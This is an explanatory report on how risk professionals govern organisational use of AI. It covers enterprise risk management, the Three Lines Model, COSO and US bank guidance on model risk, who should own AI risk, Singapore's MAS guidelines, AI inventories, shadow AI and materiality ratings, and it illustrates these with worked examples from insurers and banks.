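# How risk professionals oversee the use of AI inside organisations: decision rights, accountability and skills

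## What do risk professionals do, and what does AI change?

Risk management means identifying what could stop an organisation from meeting its objectives, deciding how much of that risk to accept, and controlling the rest. In a small firm, the owner does this informally. Banks, hospitals, manufacturers and government agencies employ specialists for it, often under a chief risk officer. These specialists, called the risk function, set the rules for managing risk across the organisation, challenge the people who take risks, and report to the board.

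A risk that starts in one department can cause damage in another, so many organisations manage all their risks together, based on how those risks could affect their objectives. Practitioners call this enterprise risk management (ERM), and it has two main standards. One is *Enterprise Risk Management* (2017), from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a private body sponsored by five associations of accountants, finance executives and internal auditors. The other is ISO 31000, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which gives guidelines for any type of risk in any sector. ISO has a third edition in draft to replace the 2018 text.

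COSO defines enterprise risk management (ERM) as the culture, capabilities and practices that managers apply when they choose a strategy and carry it out, rather than as a department. A sales director who lets customers pay later is managing a risk, well or badly, even if the risk function never reviews the decision.

### The cycle from objective to report

COSO lists twenty ERM principles, but a cycle of five steps covers the core of them. For example, a wholesaler ships goods and collects the money sixty days later. Its objective is to collect what customers owe, and the risk is that a large customer fails to pay. A control is an action that people take, under a policy or procedure, to make such a loss less likely or smaller. Here it might be a credit check on every new customer and a limit on what any one customer may owe. The risk that remains after the control is the residual risk, since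 a customer with a clean record can still go bankrupt. In the last step, reporting, the credit manager tells the executives and the board how much is outstanding, how much is late, and whether the total is still tolerable. If it isn't, the company tightens the control or sells less on credit, and the cycle starts again.

What counts as tolerable depends on the risk appetite, the amount and kind of risk the board will accept in pursuit of its objectives. *From Guidance to Action* (Luttenton, Samp and Stone, 2026), a paper that COSO commissioned, gives the example of a bank considering a move into higher-yield lending. The bank's leaders first set the losses they will accept relative to the return. They then agree on a trigger for action. If early signs of late payment go beyond that range, the bank makes fewer new loans and changes how it vets borrowers. Luttenton and colleagues regard an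 appetite statement as too abstract to use until it ends with what the organisation will do in response ("then we will").

The early signs in that example are key risk indicators, measurements that warn of a rising risk before the loss occurs. Beasley, Branson and Hancock (2010), in *Developing Key Risk Indicators to Strengthen Enterprise Risk Management*, contrast them with ordinary performance figures. Last quarter's unpaid invoices show a company which customers have already defaulted, while the published accounts of its 25 largest customers may show which are heading towards default. In their other example, the managers of a chain of family buffet restaurants watch petrol prices, because families who spend more on petrol eat out less. When prices rise, the managers switch their advertising to cheaper menus. Beasley and colleagues advise looking for indicators close to the root cause,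 since those leave the most time to act. However, an early indicator will also raise more false alarms, because petrol prices can rise without keeping customers away.

Many organisations go through these steps without getting much out of them. Luttenton and colleagues report a January 2026 survey of risk leaders and practitioners in which 98% of respondents thought ERM should play a more strategic role, but only 7% of ERM programmes were fully integrated into strategy decisions. The second figure deserves more weight because respondents were admitting a shortcoming in their own programmes, whereas people who work in risk could be expected to favour a bigger role for it.

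Part of the problem is how teams score risks. Many multiply each risk's likelihood by its impact and plot the result on a coloured chart called a heat map. Executives don't want to own a risk rated red, so meetings turn into negotiations over the score, and the exposure doesn't change. Multiplying can also hide a rare, severe outcome behind a moderate score. This matters for AI because a system that is almost always right, but badly wrong in a few cases among many thousands, can look harmless when scored this way.

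### Three lines

The standard description of who does what is the Three Lines Model, from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), that profession's international body. At the top the IIA puts the governing body, usually a board of directors. The board answers to stakeholders for oversight of the organisation, determines the risk appetite, and delegates money and authority to management. Below the board are three roles:

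- People in first-line roles provide the organisation's products and services and manage the risks that come with them. The IIA counts back-office staff, such as human resources, in this line.
- People in second-line roles bring expertise on risk. They support, monitor and challenge the first line.
- Internal audit, the third line, checks the work of both and gives the board independent assurance about it.

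At the wholesaler, the sales director grants credit and owns the risk of non-payment. A credit-risk specialist works out how to set credit limits and questions exceptions to them. Later, an internal auditor checks a sample of accounts to see whether staff applied the limits.

One reason to separate these roles is that a sales director with a target to meet has an incentive to judge customers creditworthy. The specialist has less at stake but still works for management, and the IIA acknowledges that second-line staff are never fully independent of management, whatever their reporting lines. Internal audit is independent. To stay that way, it takes no part in management decisions and does not give assurance on activities it was recently responsible for. If the head of internal audit also runs ERM, as happens in some organisations, the board needs a qualified outsider to review ERM.

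Until 2020 the model was called the Three Lines of Defense. The IIA dropped "defense" when it revised the model that year, arguing in *IIA Issues Important Update to Three Lines Model* (2020) that decisions about risk are as much about seizing opportunities as about defensive moves. The revised model also lets organisations blend first- and second-line roles, so that one team or person may hold both, which a firm of thirty people could hardly avoid. But someone who takes a risk cannot review it independently. An organisation can limit this problem by having its second-line staff report directly to the board, and the law requires such arrangements at some regulated financial institutions. Risk professionals have not agreed which line should own the risks of AI.

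### Predictive models, generative AI and agents

"AI" covers technologies that go wrong in different ways. A predictive model uses patterns in past data to estimate, for example, the chance that a borrower will default or the number of coats a shop will sell in November. Generative AI produces new content, such as text, images and computer code. An AI agent uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with limited human input. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) describes an agent for an accounts department that pulls the ledger data, runs the reconciliations, assigns follow-up tasks to staff, escalates the exceptions and compiles a package for review. COSO treats agents as an extension of generative AI. Its definition of AI excludes older automation that only follows rules a programmer wrote.

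Risk managers can usefully distinguish between an AI system's wrong outputs and its wrong actions. A wrong forecast or paragraph does no harm until somebody relies on it, unless the company uses it to make decisions automatically. When an AI agent makes a mistake, it may already have acted, for example by sending a payment out of the company's account.

Organisations that build or sell AI systems are called providers, and those that use them in their own work are called deployers. An insurer that buys a tool for sorting claims is a deployer. If it also develops its own tool and sells it to other insurers, it becomes a provider too. Deployers have to manage the risk of a system even though they have limited information about it. COSO points out that a company that gets generative AI from a vendor can find out little about the training data, the timing of model updates or the vendor's own controls.

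### Why AI is harder to oversee than ordinary software

Conventional business software gives the same output for the same input, and its behaviour changes when somebody changes the program or its settings. Organisations can therefore follow a simple routine of testing the software before launch, approving it, and reviewing it when a new version comes out. COSO's 2026 guidance, which adapts its 2013 internal control framework to generative AI, lists five characteristics of the technology that make this routine inadequate or somewhat less burdensome. The failures COSO describes are teaching examples with no company named, and they illustrate how things go wrong without measuring how often.

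Generative AI is probabilistic. It produces a likely answer, and a wrong answer can be as fluent as a right one. In one of COSO's examples, a procurement team uses a generative tool to extract discount terms from supplier contracts. The discount in a new vendor template is worded in an unfamiliar way, and the tool records "no discount". The system doesn't crash and the entry looks correct, so a buyer who trusts it will pay full price. COSO advises treating every output as a claim that needs validation.

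The model behind an AI tool, the instructions that staff give it and the data it draws on can also change, sometimes without notice. COSO describes a legal team that used a tool to find "termination for convenience" clauses, which let a party leave a contract without giving a reason. The tool's accuracy fell after a vendor updated the underlying text-recognition software, although the lawyers had changed nothing. Their quarterly monitoring caught the drop, and they restored the old version within 24 hours. But with quarterly checks, a fault of this kind could go unnoticed for almost three months.

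Problems can also arise when the business changes and the AI does not adapt. In another of COSO's cases, an accounting team used generative AI to record expected expenses based on the pattern of past invoices. When one supplier switched from monthly to quarterly billing, the system missed the change and left out the monthly expense. The accountants found the gap only when they compared the month's figures with what they had expected. The books closed late and needed an adjustment the following month.

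The next difficulty is scale. Unlike a clerk who misreads one invoice, an automated process repeats the same mistake on every similar document until someone stops it. COSO gives the example of a logistics team that used generative AI to merge data from several carriers into one format. When one carrier changed the layout of its data, the fuel surcharges dropped out of the cost reports downstream. Conventional software can fail this way too, but the error is harder to spot with generative AI because the output may still look complete and plausible.

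Employees can also start using AI without the budget, project and IT department that a new accounting system requires, because a chatbot needs only a browser. Suppose a salesperson pastes a confidential customer contract into a free chatbot to get a summary before a meeting. The contract has left the company, and the risk function doesn't know the tool is in use. COSO calls such unauthorised use "shadow AI". Official tools can also leak information: in another COSO case, an AI assistant drafted customer emails that sometimes contained unreleased product plans.

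The remaining characteristic, which COSO presents as a benefit, is that generative AI can help to govern generative AI. A company can run the same contract through several independent models and send any disagreement to a lawyer, or use software to scan more outputs than any team could read. This works only to the extent that the models make different mistakes. If the legal team above adds a second model as a check, and both models misread the same blurred fax in the same way, the team will have a wrong answer recorded as verified. COSO notes that monitoring systems themselves need monitoring.

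COSO wrote this list for generative AI, and it fits predictive models less closely. A typical credit-scoring model gives the same applicant the same score until somebody retrains it, and few employees could build one quickly. But it is still wrong about some borrowers, repeats its errors at scale, and becomes less accurate as the economy moves away from the data it was trained on. For both kinds of system, the residual risk may change within months of a manager approving it, so a sign-off at launch gives much less assurance than it does for conventional software.

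AI governance has developed more slowly than AI use. In 2026 Deloitte, which advises companies on AI governance, reported that 25% of organisations say they have a fully implemented AI governance programme and 21% say they have a mature governance model for autonomous agents. These percentages don't measure how many organisations use AI. Organisations may also overrate their own governance, so the true shares may well be lower.

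### Overseeing AI and using it

Risk professionals also use AI in their own work. Luttenton and colleagues describe a risk manager who has five hours a week for ERM and spends one of them looking for signs that something has changed. They suggest that he use AI to summarise incident notes and customer complaints so that he can refresh his list of warning signs quickly. This report is about overseeing AI, which means keeping the whole organisation's use of it within the risk appetite, including in lending, hiring and claims. That includes the risk team's own use. A risk team that relies on an AI summary of complaints is itself a deployer, and somebody outside the team should be checking what the summary leaves out.

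## Who should own AI risk?

People who argue about who should own AI risk often mean different things by "own". Suppose an insurer buys a tool that reads household claims and sorts them into three groups: pay, ask for more evidence, or send to a fraud investigator. Somebody has to answer for whether honest customers are paid and most dishonest ones are refused. Somebody also has to set the rules, such as how many honest claims the tool may wrongly send to an investigator. Testing whether the tool stays within those rules and reporting the results to the board, even when the claims department would rather not discuss them, are two more separate jobs.

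The insurer could give these jobs to the claims department, the risk function, a dedicated AI office or a committee drawn from several departments. Each suits some of these jobs better than others.

### The business unit that uses the system

Under the Three Lines Model, the claims director owns the risk because her department takes it. She also knows things an outsider would need months to learn, such as that burst-pipe claims pile up every January and staff then check the small ones less carefully. She can act on what she finds, since she controls the people who would sort claims by hand if she switched the tool off. CDO Magazine's *AI Governance* also assigns the business owner the effect on customers and the question of whether the model should exist at all. A data scientist can measure how often the tool is right, but the business must decide whether it wants software to pick the customers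 who face a fraud investigation.

Buying the tool from a vendor doesn't change this. In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework its examiners can use to assess banks' AI. ("Super intelligence" is now the US government's term for AI.) Under the framework, a bank that outsources the development or hosting of a system generally remains accountable for that system's risks, according to law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary, *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026). The framework covers only banks, but the reasoning fits the insurer too, because the vendor has no relationship with the people whose claims the tool sorts.

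Leaving everything to the claims director is risky because she has a target for cost per claim. The tool cuts that cost from the first day, while its errors show up late or never. An honest customer who gets a letter from a fraud investigator may drop the claim. The department then records a withdrawn claim, and a busy director could easily count it as a fraud prevented. Even an honest director could make this mistake if she questions good news less than bad news.

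She also can't see the risks outside her own department. If the claims, recruitment and call-centre teams each buy a tool built on the same underlying model, three directors each own a modest risk, but one bad update from the model's developer affects all three tools at once. In the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), US bank regulators say it is sound practice to assess risk across models as well as individually, since shared data or assumptions can affect several of them together.

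### The risk function, and the problem of self-review

The risk function can see all three purchases, make "high risk" mean the same thing in claims as in recruitment, and tell the board about a problem that a director would prefer to fix quietly. This makes it the natural owner of the rules and the reporting. Some organisations also ask it to approve every AI system or to design and run the tests, often because the business units have nobody who can.

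One problem with having the risk function approve AI tools is that the claims director stops worrying about them. A wrong referral then starts to look like the risk function's mistake, although nobody meant to transfer the responsibility. Approval also causes delays, which tempt staff to use unapproved tools.

Risk professionals' most serious objection is the problem of self-review, which is that people who approve and run a control cannot judge it independently. At the insurer, for example, the risk function decides in January that the tool may refer no more than 2% of honest claims to investigators. The claims department has nobody who can test the tool, so the risk team designs the test, picks 200 claims a month and checks them by hand. In March the chief risk officer approves the launch based on the results. In September complaints rise, and a board member asks whether the monthly test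 is any good. The people best placed to answer are in the risk function, which designed the test, ran it and relied on it to approve the launch.

Incentives are part of the problem, since a bad answer means telling the board that they approved a faulty tool. But there would be a problem even if everyone were honest. Suppose the team took its 200 claims from those that customers filed online, because these were the easiest to collect. If nobody thought in January that the tool might treat paper claims differently, the same people are unlikely to think of it in September, but a newcomer might ask about it immediately.

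This argument still allows a risk team to write a rule, advise on how to meet it and check whether others follow it, since the team isn't reviewing its own work. The conflict begins when the team also approves the system or operates the control. The insurer can partly address that conflict by asking internal audit, or risk staff who had no part in the launch, to examine the test.

The counterargument is that independence is worth little without knowledge. Suppose, for example, that a risk analyst who has spent ten years on fire and flood exposure receives a 60-page test report from the tool's vendor. He can confirm that no section is blank, but he can't tell whether the vendor tested the tool on claims it had already used for training, which would make the results look much better than they will be in practice. If he signs the report, he may do harm, because the claims director and the board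 will believe that somebody has checked the tool.

The OCC has taken a similar view of the people who approve an AI system's individual outputs. According to National Law Review's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"*, a reviewer needs the expertise, information, authority and capacity to reject or halt an action, and merely clicking a button to approve it may not be meaningful oversight. The OCC was writing about day-to-day supervision, not the review of whole systems, but an analyst who approves a system based on a report he can't follow is in much the same position.

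Both arguments seem right, but they conflict over who should test the tool. Avoiding self-review is a reason to give the testing to someone other than the people who built or bought it, but those people are often the only ones who know enough to do it well.

### Effective challenge

US bank regulators use the term "effective challenge" for review that avoids both failures. Their main text on the subject from 2011 was SR 11-7, a letter from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. It covered model risk, the potential for financial harm from using a model, including from decisions that people base on its output. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with revised guidance, which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2.

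In the new text the agencies define effective challenge as critical analysis by objective experts who evaluate model risk and bring about appropriate changes, from a model's development through to its monitoring in use. The Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies set three conditions for the people who do this:

- They have the expertise to carry out a critical and objective review.
- They are independent enough to stay objective.
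- They have the organisational standing and influence to get changes made.

The analyst with the 60-page report lacks expertise, and the risk team that designed its own test lacks independence. Standing gets less attention than either. Suppose the insurer hires an excellent statistician who reports to nobody in the claims department, and she finds that the tool sends too many elderly customers to investigators. If the claims director can launch the tool anyway, her review doesn't count as a challenge under the agencies' definition, which requires reviewers to effect changes as well as find faults.

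SR 26-2 also bears on where a bank should place its validators, who evaluate whether a model performs as expected and where its limits lie. The agencies write that the quality of validation depends on the rigour and effectiveness of the review rather than on how the bank organises its risk function. A bank could cite this to support moving validation into the first line, next to the developers. But the agencies kept independence among their three conditions, and elsewhere in the guidance they warn about conflicting incentives between the groups that develop models and the groups that validate them. The fairest reading is that a separate validation unit is neither strictly necessary for independence nor proof of it. The bank still has to make sure that validators can find fault with a model without harming their own careers.

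An organisation can check whether its validators are challenging models by looking at what past reviews changed. If a bank's validators reviewed forty models in two years and never delayed a launch, narrowed a use or sent a model back, then either all forty were excellent or nobody was challenging them. This test follows from the agencies' definition, though they don't propose it themselves.

The guidance also lets developers do some of the testing themselves, together with the model's users. Validation then generally takes place before the model is first used. Internal audit doesn't repeat the testing or validation. It evaluates whether the bank's model risk practices are rigorous and effective and whether staff follow the policies. This arrangement still reflects the three lines, although the agencies no longer place much emphasis on the structure itself.

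SR 26-2 is guidance for banks. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to those with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also matter to smaller banks with many complex models. It sets no enforceable standards, and regulators won't criticise a bank just for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a breach of law or to unsafe practices. Organisations outside banking, such as insurers, hospitals and retailers, can use the guidance only as a source of ideas.

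The guidance also leaves out generative and agentic AI, the systems that many organisations now worry about most. In a footnote, the agencies exclude them as novel and rapidly evolving, and add that a bank's general risk management and governance should determine the controls for anything outside the guidance. SR 26-2 would therefore apply to a bank's claims tool that produced a fraud score from past data but not to one that used generative AI to read customers' letters, even though the bank would have to decide who checks the tool in either case. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticises the guidance for leaving bankers to sort out many of these concerns themselves, especially those about AI agents.

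In its bulletin on the new guidance, the OCC (2026) said the agencies planned to issue a joint request for information "in the near future" on model risk and on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. The request was still only planned on 12 June, according to CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, whose unnamed sources said examiners were already asking banks about AI governance and human oversight during routine examinations. Searches late in 2026 found no joint request. The FDIC has published its own request, described in FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*, but it is about how the FDIC examines banks' information technology.

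The OCC's November framework fills part of the gap, since it deals mainly with generative and agentic systems. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the board and senior management may identify accountable executives and an owner for each use of AI, and may give named people the authority to approve a system at important points in its life. These steps are optional because the framework creates no enforceable requirements. Greenberg Traurig also note that uses with serious consequences, rapid changes or a high degree of autonomy may warrant more independent challenge. The OCC has therefore kept the idea of effective challenge for generative AI but lets banks decide who provides it.

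### A dedicated AI office or chief AI risk officer

Some organisations create a new role. The titles can be misleading, because a chief AI officer's job is usually to expand the use of AI, whereas a chief AI risk officer's would be to keep that use within limits.

The argument for an AI risk officer is that existing departments leave gaps between them. Suppose the insurer's tool copies medical details from one customer's claim into a letter to another. The privacy team approved the data use, the security team approved the vendor, and the claims department followed its instructions. According to CDO Magazine, this is normal in large institutions, where several functions each have a budget and a mandate but none is accountable for the AI system as a whole. An AI risk officer could bring the few people who understand the technology into one team, apply the same tests to every tool, and give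 the board one person to ask. She would own the testing methods, the rules specific to AI and perhaps the reporting, while the claims director would still own the outcome.

Critics doubt that it makes sense for one person to own "AI risk". If an insurer wrongly treats a customer as a suspect, she suffers the same harm whether a clerk or a model made the mistake, and the insurer already has people responsible for treating customers fairly. The OCC (2026) agrees. It says that its examiners should not treat AI as a separate risk category and that banks need not define a separate risk appetite for it, because AI introduces or amplifies risks that banks already manage, such as credit, compliance and operational risk. A board may still choose to set a separate AI risk appetite.

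In Moody's *One inventory, one lifecycle*, Elena Marova, who advises banks for the company, argues that banks should keep a single inventory and a single governance process for all models, and add checks for AI where they need them. If a bank ran two parallel systems, both could miss a model that combines traditional statistics with machine learning. Moody's has a commercial interest in the question because it sells risk management products to banks, but the point about hybrid models still holds. Marova's argument matters most for organisations that already have a strong model risk team. For a hospital group that has never had one, an AI office may be the only way to gather enough people to test anything.

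A new office can also recreate the self-review problem. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined twelve AI developers' policies for managing catastrophic risks from their most advanced systems. Anthropic's policy establishes a Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves relevant decisions to train or deploy models and also oversees how the company carries out the policy. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the role belongs to the first line or the second. If the officer does the work of both, they are reviewing their own approvals. An insurer would create a similar conflict, and probably a worse one, if it gave one executive both a target for AI adoption and the power to approve AI tools.

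### A cross-functional committee

A committee gathers the same knowledge without creating a new executive. At the insurer, it might include people from claims, legal, security, data and risk. The lawyer knows when the company must give a customer reasons for a decision, and the security engineer knows to ask where the vendor stores photographs of people's homes. Because each member raises issues the others would miss, a committee is well suited to writing rules and discussing difficult cases before launch.

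A committee is badly suited to owning an outcome. If eight people approve a claims tool and honest customers later complain, the lawyer can say that the legal questions were in order and the engineer can say the same about security. Including every function on the committee doesn't make any of them accountable for the whole system. Committees are also slow. If one meets monthly and the vendor releases a model update the day after a meeting, the committee can't respond until the next month's meeting.

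The insurer can keep most of the benefit by making the committee advisory, so that it influences the decision but the claims director clearly makes it. The minutes record who objected and why. If the risk function objects and the director still wants to proceed, the objection goes to the chief executive.

Who sits on a risk committee also matters. Among the twelve developers, only the technology company G42 had a formal risk committee at management level, according to Stelling and colleagues. Its members are the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel. Judging by their titles, none of them runs a product. That should make it easier for the committee to say no, but it also means that the people who have to work with its decisions don't take part in making them.

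### What organisations have put in place

AI developers' policies show how they divide these jobs on paper. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve developers' policies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score for risk governance was 20%, with scores ranging from 7% for Cohere to 49% for Anthropic. A company that adopted the best provisions from all twelve policies would have scored 75%, so most of what is missing is already in some competitor's policy.

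The twelve companies had mostly written down how they would decide whether to go ahead with development or deployment, but had written much less about who could stop them. Ten scored at least 50% for having a defined procedure for these decisions, but only Microsoft explicitly designated risk owners. Seven scored 10% or less for having functions that can push back on management's decisions, and seven scored zero for internal audit of AI risk. None had established a central risk function to coordinate all of its AI risk management.

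These scores are limited evidence because they measure what companies have promised in public, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. The scoring involves judgement, and it follows an earlier framework whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also co-wrote this study. The policies cover catastrophic risks at companies that build AI, rather than how an insurer, for example, runs a claims tool. A deployer with a long-established risk function may well do better.

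Banks have such functions, and research by Moody's and the publication Risk.net suggests that many leading banks are extending them to cover AI. The share of banks that described their model risk governance as mature, meaning that they had a central inventory, defined risk tiers, independent validation and oversight, ranged from 52% of commercial banks to 67% of investment banks. Yet 42% of commercial bank respondents were still piloting or integrating AI governance. These figures are self-assessments, and a bank can call its governance mature without having decided whether the first or the second line owns the risk of a chatbot. CaixaBank, a Spanish bank, has appointed a chief AI officer and is working out with its model risk teams how the new role will fit with theirs.

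### Dividing the jobs for one system

The arguments so far support splitting the jobs rather than giving them all to a single owner. The table shows one reasonable way to do this for the claims tool, with a version for a firm of thirty people, such as a small insurance broker that handles claims on an insurer's behalf.

| Job | Who does it at the insurer | Who challenges or checks it | In a firm of thirty |
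|---|---|---|---|
| Set the limit on wrong referrals | Risk function proposes, board approves | Claims director can contest the proposal | Owner writes it down on one page |
| Decide to use the tool and answer for the outcome | Claims director | Risk function can block the launch | Operations manager |
| Test before launch and every month | Analysts in the claims department | Risk specialist repeats part of the test on claims she picks herself | Operations manager tests, finance manager picks and rechecks a sample |
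| Suspend the tool | Claims director or chief risk officer, either one alone | Chief executive decides whether to restart it | Either manager alone |
| Report results | Chief risk officer reports to the board | Claims director can add comments but not edit | Finance manager reports to the owner |
| Check that the arrangement works | Internal audit | Board | Outside reviewer |

The claims department does the testing because its staff know what a normal claim looks like. The risk specialist picks her own sample of claims so that she doesn't repeat the analysts' oversights, such as leaving out paper claims. She needs enough technical knowledge to do this, and if nobody in the risk function has it, the insurer will have to train someone or hire help before it can rely on her check.

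The risk function can block a launch but doesn't approve one, so the claims director can't say later that somebody else made the decision. This arrangement only partly removes the self-review problem, because risk staff who chose not to block the tool in March will have some reason to defend that choice in September. Internal audit therefore reviews their work too.

A small firm can't staff three lines, and the Three Lines Model lets it combine roles. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies also accept that an organisation with simple operations may manage model risk less rigorously than a complex one, and may use outside help if it oversees that help properly. According to FindKnowDo's *OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks*, the OCC has confirmed that community banks don't have to validate their models every year, and that examiners won't criticise a bank solely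 for how often it does so if its approach suits its risks. Small banks that answer to state regulators may face more specific questions about AI. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and their umbrella group has published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners, as Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*.

Even a small firm should have a second person overseeing the tool. The operations manager who chose it will tend to think it works, so somebody else has to pick the claims for rechecking and be able to switch the tool off without asking her. In the firm of thirty, that is the finance manager, who needs perhaps half a day a month and some training in what to look for. A firm with only one manager could swap reviews with another firm of its size. The vendor can explain how its tool works but shouldn't be the outside reviewer,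 because it could lose a customer if the review goes badly.

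## How does a risk function oversee AI from request to retirement?

Suppose a bank receives 40,000 applications for personal loans a year, and its head of lending wants to buy a tool that predicts how likely each applicant is to default. The tool would fast-track the safest half, send 35% to a loan officer, and refuse the remaining 15%, about 6,000 people a year, without anyone reading their applications. The head of lending will be accountable for the outcome. The risk function has to make sure the bank knows about the tool, understands how much harm it could do, and keeps checking it for as long as it runs.

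### What Singapore's regulator expects

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, has produced one of the most detailed regulatory accounts of this work. *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (MAS, 2024) sets out what it learned from its 2024 review of how large banks managed AI. MAS published draft guidelines for comment in November 2025 (MAS, 2025) and issued the final Guidelines on AI Risk Management on 7 October 2026. According to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, they apply to all financial institutions in Singapore and to all forms of AI, including generative AI and agents.

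The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026) lists four expectations:

- The board and senior management oversee AI risk, with clear accountabilities and a clear risk appetite.
- The institution identifies, assesses and manages AI risks across each system's life, and reviews its controls regularly.
- The institution manages the risks of AI from outside suppliers and remains accountable for it. If it can't bring those risks within its appetite, it should consider limiting, suspending or replacing the service.
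- The extent and sophistication of the controls depend on how much risk the institution is exposed to.

Under MAS's consultation draft, an institution with material AI risk was to set up a cross-functional committee, according to CNPLaw's *Evolving regulatory expectations for AI risk management for financial institutions*. The final version lets institutions use their existing governance structures instead, as long as these provide adequate oversight and coordination.

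MAS also clarified that basic policies, such as a ban on entering confidential client information, are enough where poor performance by the AI is unlikely to materially harm the firm, its customers or other stakeholders. Examples in The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026) are drafting and proofreading emails, summarising internal meeting notes and designing marketing materials.

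By 7 October 2027, institutions should have board oversight, an inventory of their AI and a way to assess how material each use is. By 7 October 2028, they should also meet the expectations on controls across a system's life, outside suppliers, skilled staff and technology, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *金管局发布AI风险管理指引 机构用第三方AI须担主责* (2026). The order makes sense because a bank can't control systems it doesn't know about. However, a bank could know for a year that its loan tool is high-risk before the detailed expectations on testing and monitoring apply.

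MAS guidelines are not law, and departing from them is not an offence, but MAS can count it against a firm when assessing how well the firm manages risk.

Firms that want more practical help can use a toolkit that MAS published in March 2026. It was developed by MindForge, a consortium of 24 banks, insurers, capital-market firms and other organisations. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector* (2026), the toolkit covers traditional AI, generative AI and agents, and its main part is a handbook on putting AI risk management into practice, with a supplement of case studies. Linklaters' *Singapore MAS consortium releases comprehensive AI risk management handbook* also describes an executive handbook for institutions with different levels of AI experience. The firms that must follow the rules helped to write the toolkit, so its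 methods are likely to be workable, but they may also favour what large firms already do.

### The request and the inventory entry

The head of lending begins by requesting the loan tool. She describes the decision she wants it to make, who will be affected, what result would justify the cost and what result would make her give the tool up. The risk function asks whether a simpler method would work and whether the bank has rejected a similar tool before.

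It should also ask how well the loan officers do the job today. Suppose 4% of the people they approve default, and applicants wait two days for an answer. If nobody records these figures before the launch, the bank will find it hard to tell later whether the tool improved anything. The record at this stage is the request, with the current figures attached.

The risk function then opens an entry in the AI inventory, the register of the bank's AI systems. It does this at the request stage because even a small trial can affect real applicants. According to The Straits Times, MAS expects the inventory to cover details such as the approved uses, the training data and the people accountable. Mondaq's *Navigating AI Risk Management In Financial Institutions In Singapore* reports that the draft also mentioned the system's dependencies, risk rating and validation status. The head of lending supplies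 the facts, and the risk function checks them and follows up on any that are missing.

One entry for each use is better than one for each product. If the marketing team later uses a credit tool to choose who receives loan offers, that use affects different people and can fail in different ways. A single entry for the tool would hide the new use.

### Finding the AI that nobody registered

The loan tool is easy to register because somebody asked for permission to buy it, but other AI comes into use at the bank without anyone requesting it. Fintech News Singapore's *Proposed rules show MAS is ready to end unchecked AI growth* claims that a surprising number of financial institutions don't realise how many of their internal tools count as AI, though it gives no figure.

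Staff's unauthorised use of AI, known as shadow AI, leaves some traces. The IT department can search its network records for visits to known AI services and check which browser extensions staff have installed. The finance department can look for AI subscriptions in expense claims. The risk function can also ask staff directly, and it will learn more if it promises not to punish anyone who answers honestly. An employee who expects to be disciplined will keep quiet and may switch to a personal phone, where the organisation can't see what they do.

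AI inside purchased software needs a different search, because the employees who use it may not know it is there. CNPLaw calls this "silent creeping" and gives customer-management and telephone systems as examples. Suppose the supplier of the bank's telephone system adds a feature that rates how angry each caller sounds. The bank bought the system three years ago, so no new purchase alerts the risk function. The bank can ask suppliers about AI at each contract renewal, require them to give notice of new AI features, and have the IT department keep them off until someone has reviewed them.

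Even a bank that does all this will have an incomplete inventory. Staff find new uses for registered tools, suppliers change products between renewals, and people disagree about whether an old scoring spreadsheet is AI. Registering a tool also creates work for the person who does it, so busy managers have a reason to decide that their tools don't count as AI.

The risk function can still estimate how many uses of AI it has missed, with a method ecologists use to count fish in a lake. Suppose a staff survey finds 60 uses, and a search of network and purchasing records finds 50, of which 30 also appeared in the survey. The survey found 30 of the 50 uses in the records, or 60%. If it found the same share of all the bank's uses, the total is 60 ÷ 0.6 = 100. The survey and the records search together found 80 different uses, so about 20 remain that neither found.

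The calculation assumes that missing a use in one search does not make the other search more likely to miss it. This assumption is too generous, because both searches will probably miss an employee's use of a chatbot on her own phone, so the true number of missing uses is probably above 20. Even so, a board learns more from being told that the organisation has found about 80% of uses at best than from being told that the inventory is complete.

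### Rating how much harm a failure could do

A materiality assessment rates each use of AI by how much harm its failure could do, and the rating determines how strict the controls are. MAS's draft proposed three dimensions, which Chambers' *Fintech 2026* (2026) defines as follows. Impact is the potential consequence if the AI fails or someone misuses it. Complexity comes from the technology, its novelty or its data. Reliance depends on how far people take part in or oversee the process the AI supports.

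It is less clear whether the final Guidelines kept all three factors. The Straits Times mentions the consequences of poor performance and how autonomous the system is, which correspond closely to impact and reliance, but not complexity. A firm in Singapore should therefore check the final wording before it builds a form around the draft's three headings. Those headings are still useful for comparing the loan tool with an assistant that drafts emails for bank staff.

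| | Loan tool | Email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Impact | High: a wrong refusal denies someone credit, and the errors may fall mostly on one group | Low: a poor draft wastes a few minutes |
| Complexity | Medium: the method is well known, but the vendor discloses little about its data | High: nobody can fully predict what a generative model will write |
| Reliance | High: the tool refuses 6,000 people a year with no person involved | Low: an employee reads each draft before sending it |
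| Overall rating | High | Low |
| Tests before use | Bank tests it on its own past applications, and a specialist outside the lending team repeats part of the test | IT department checks the privacy and security settings |
| Monitoring | Monthly report to the risk function | Yearly check that staff still use it only for routine emails |
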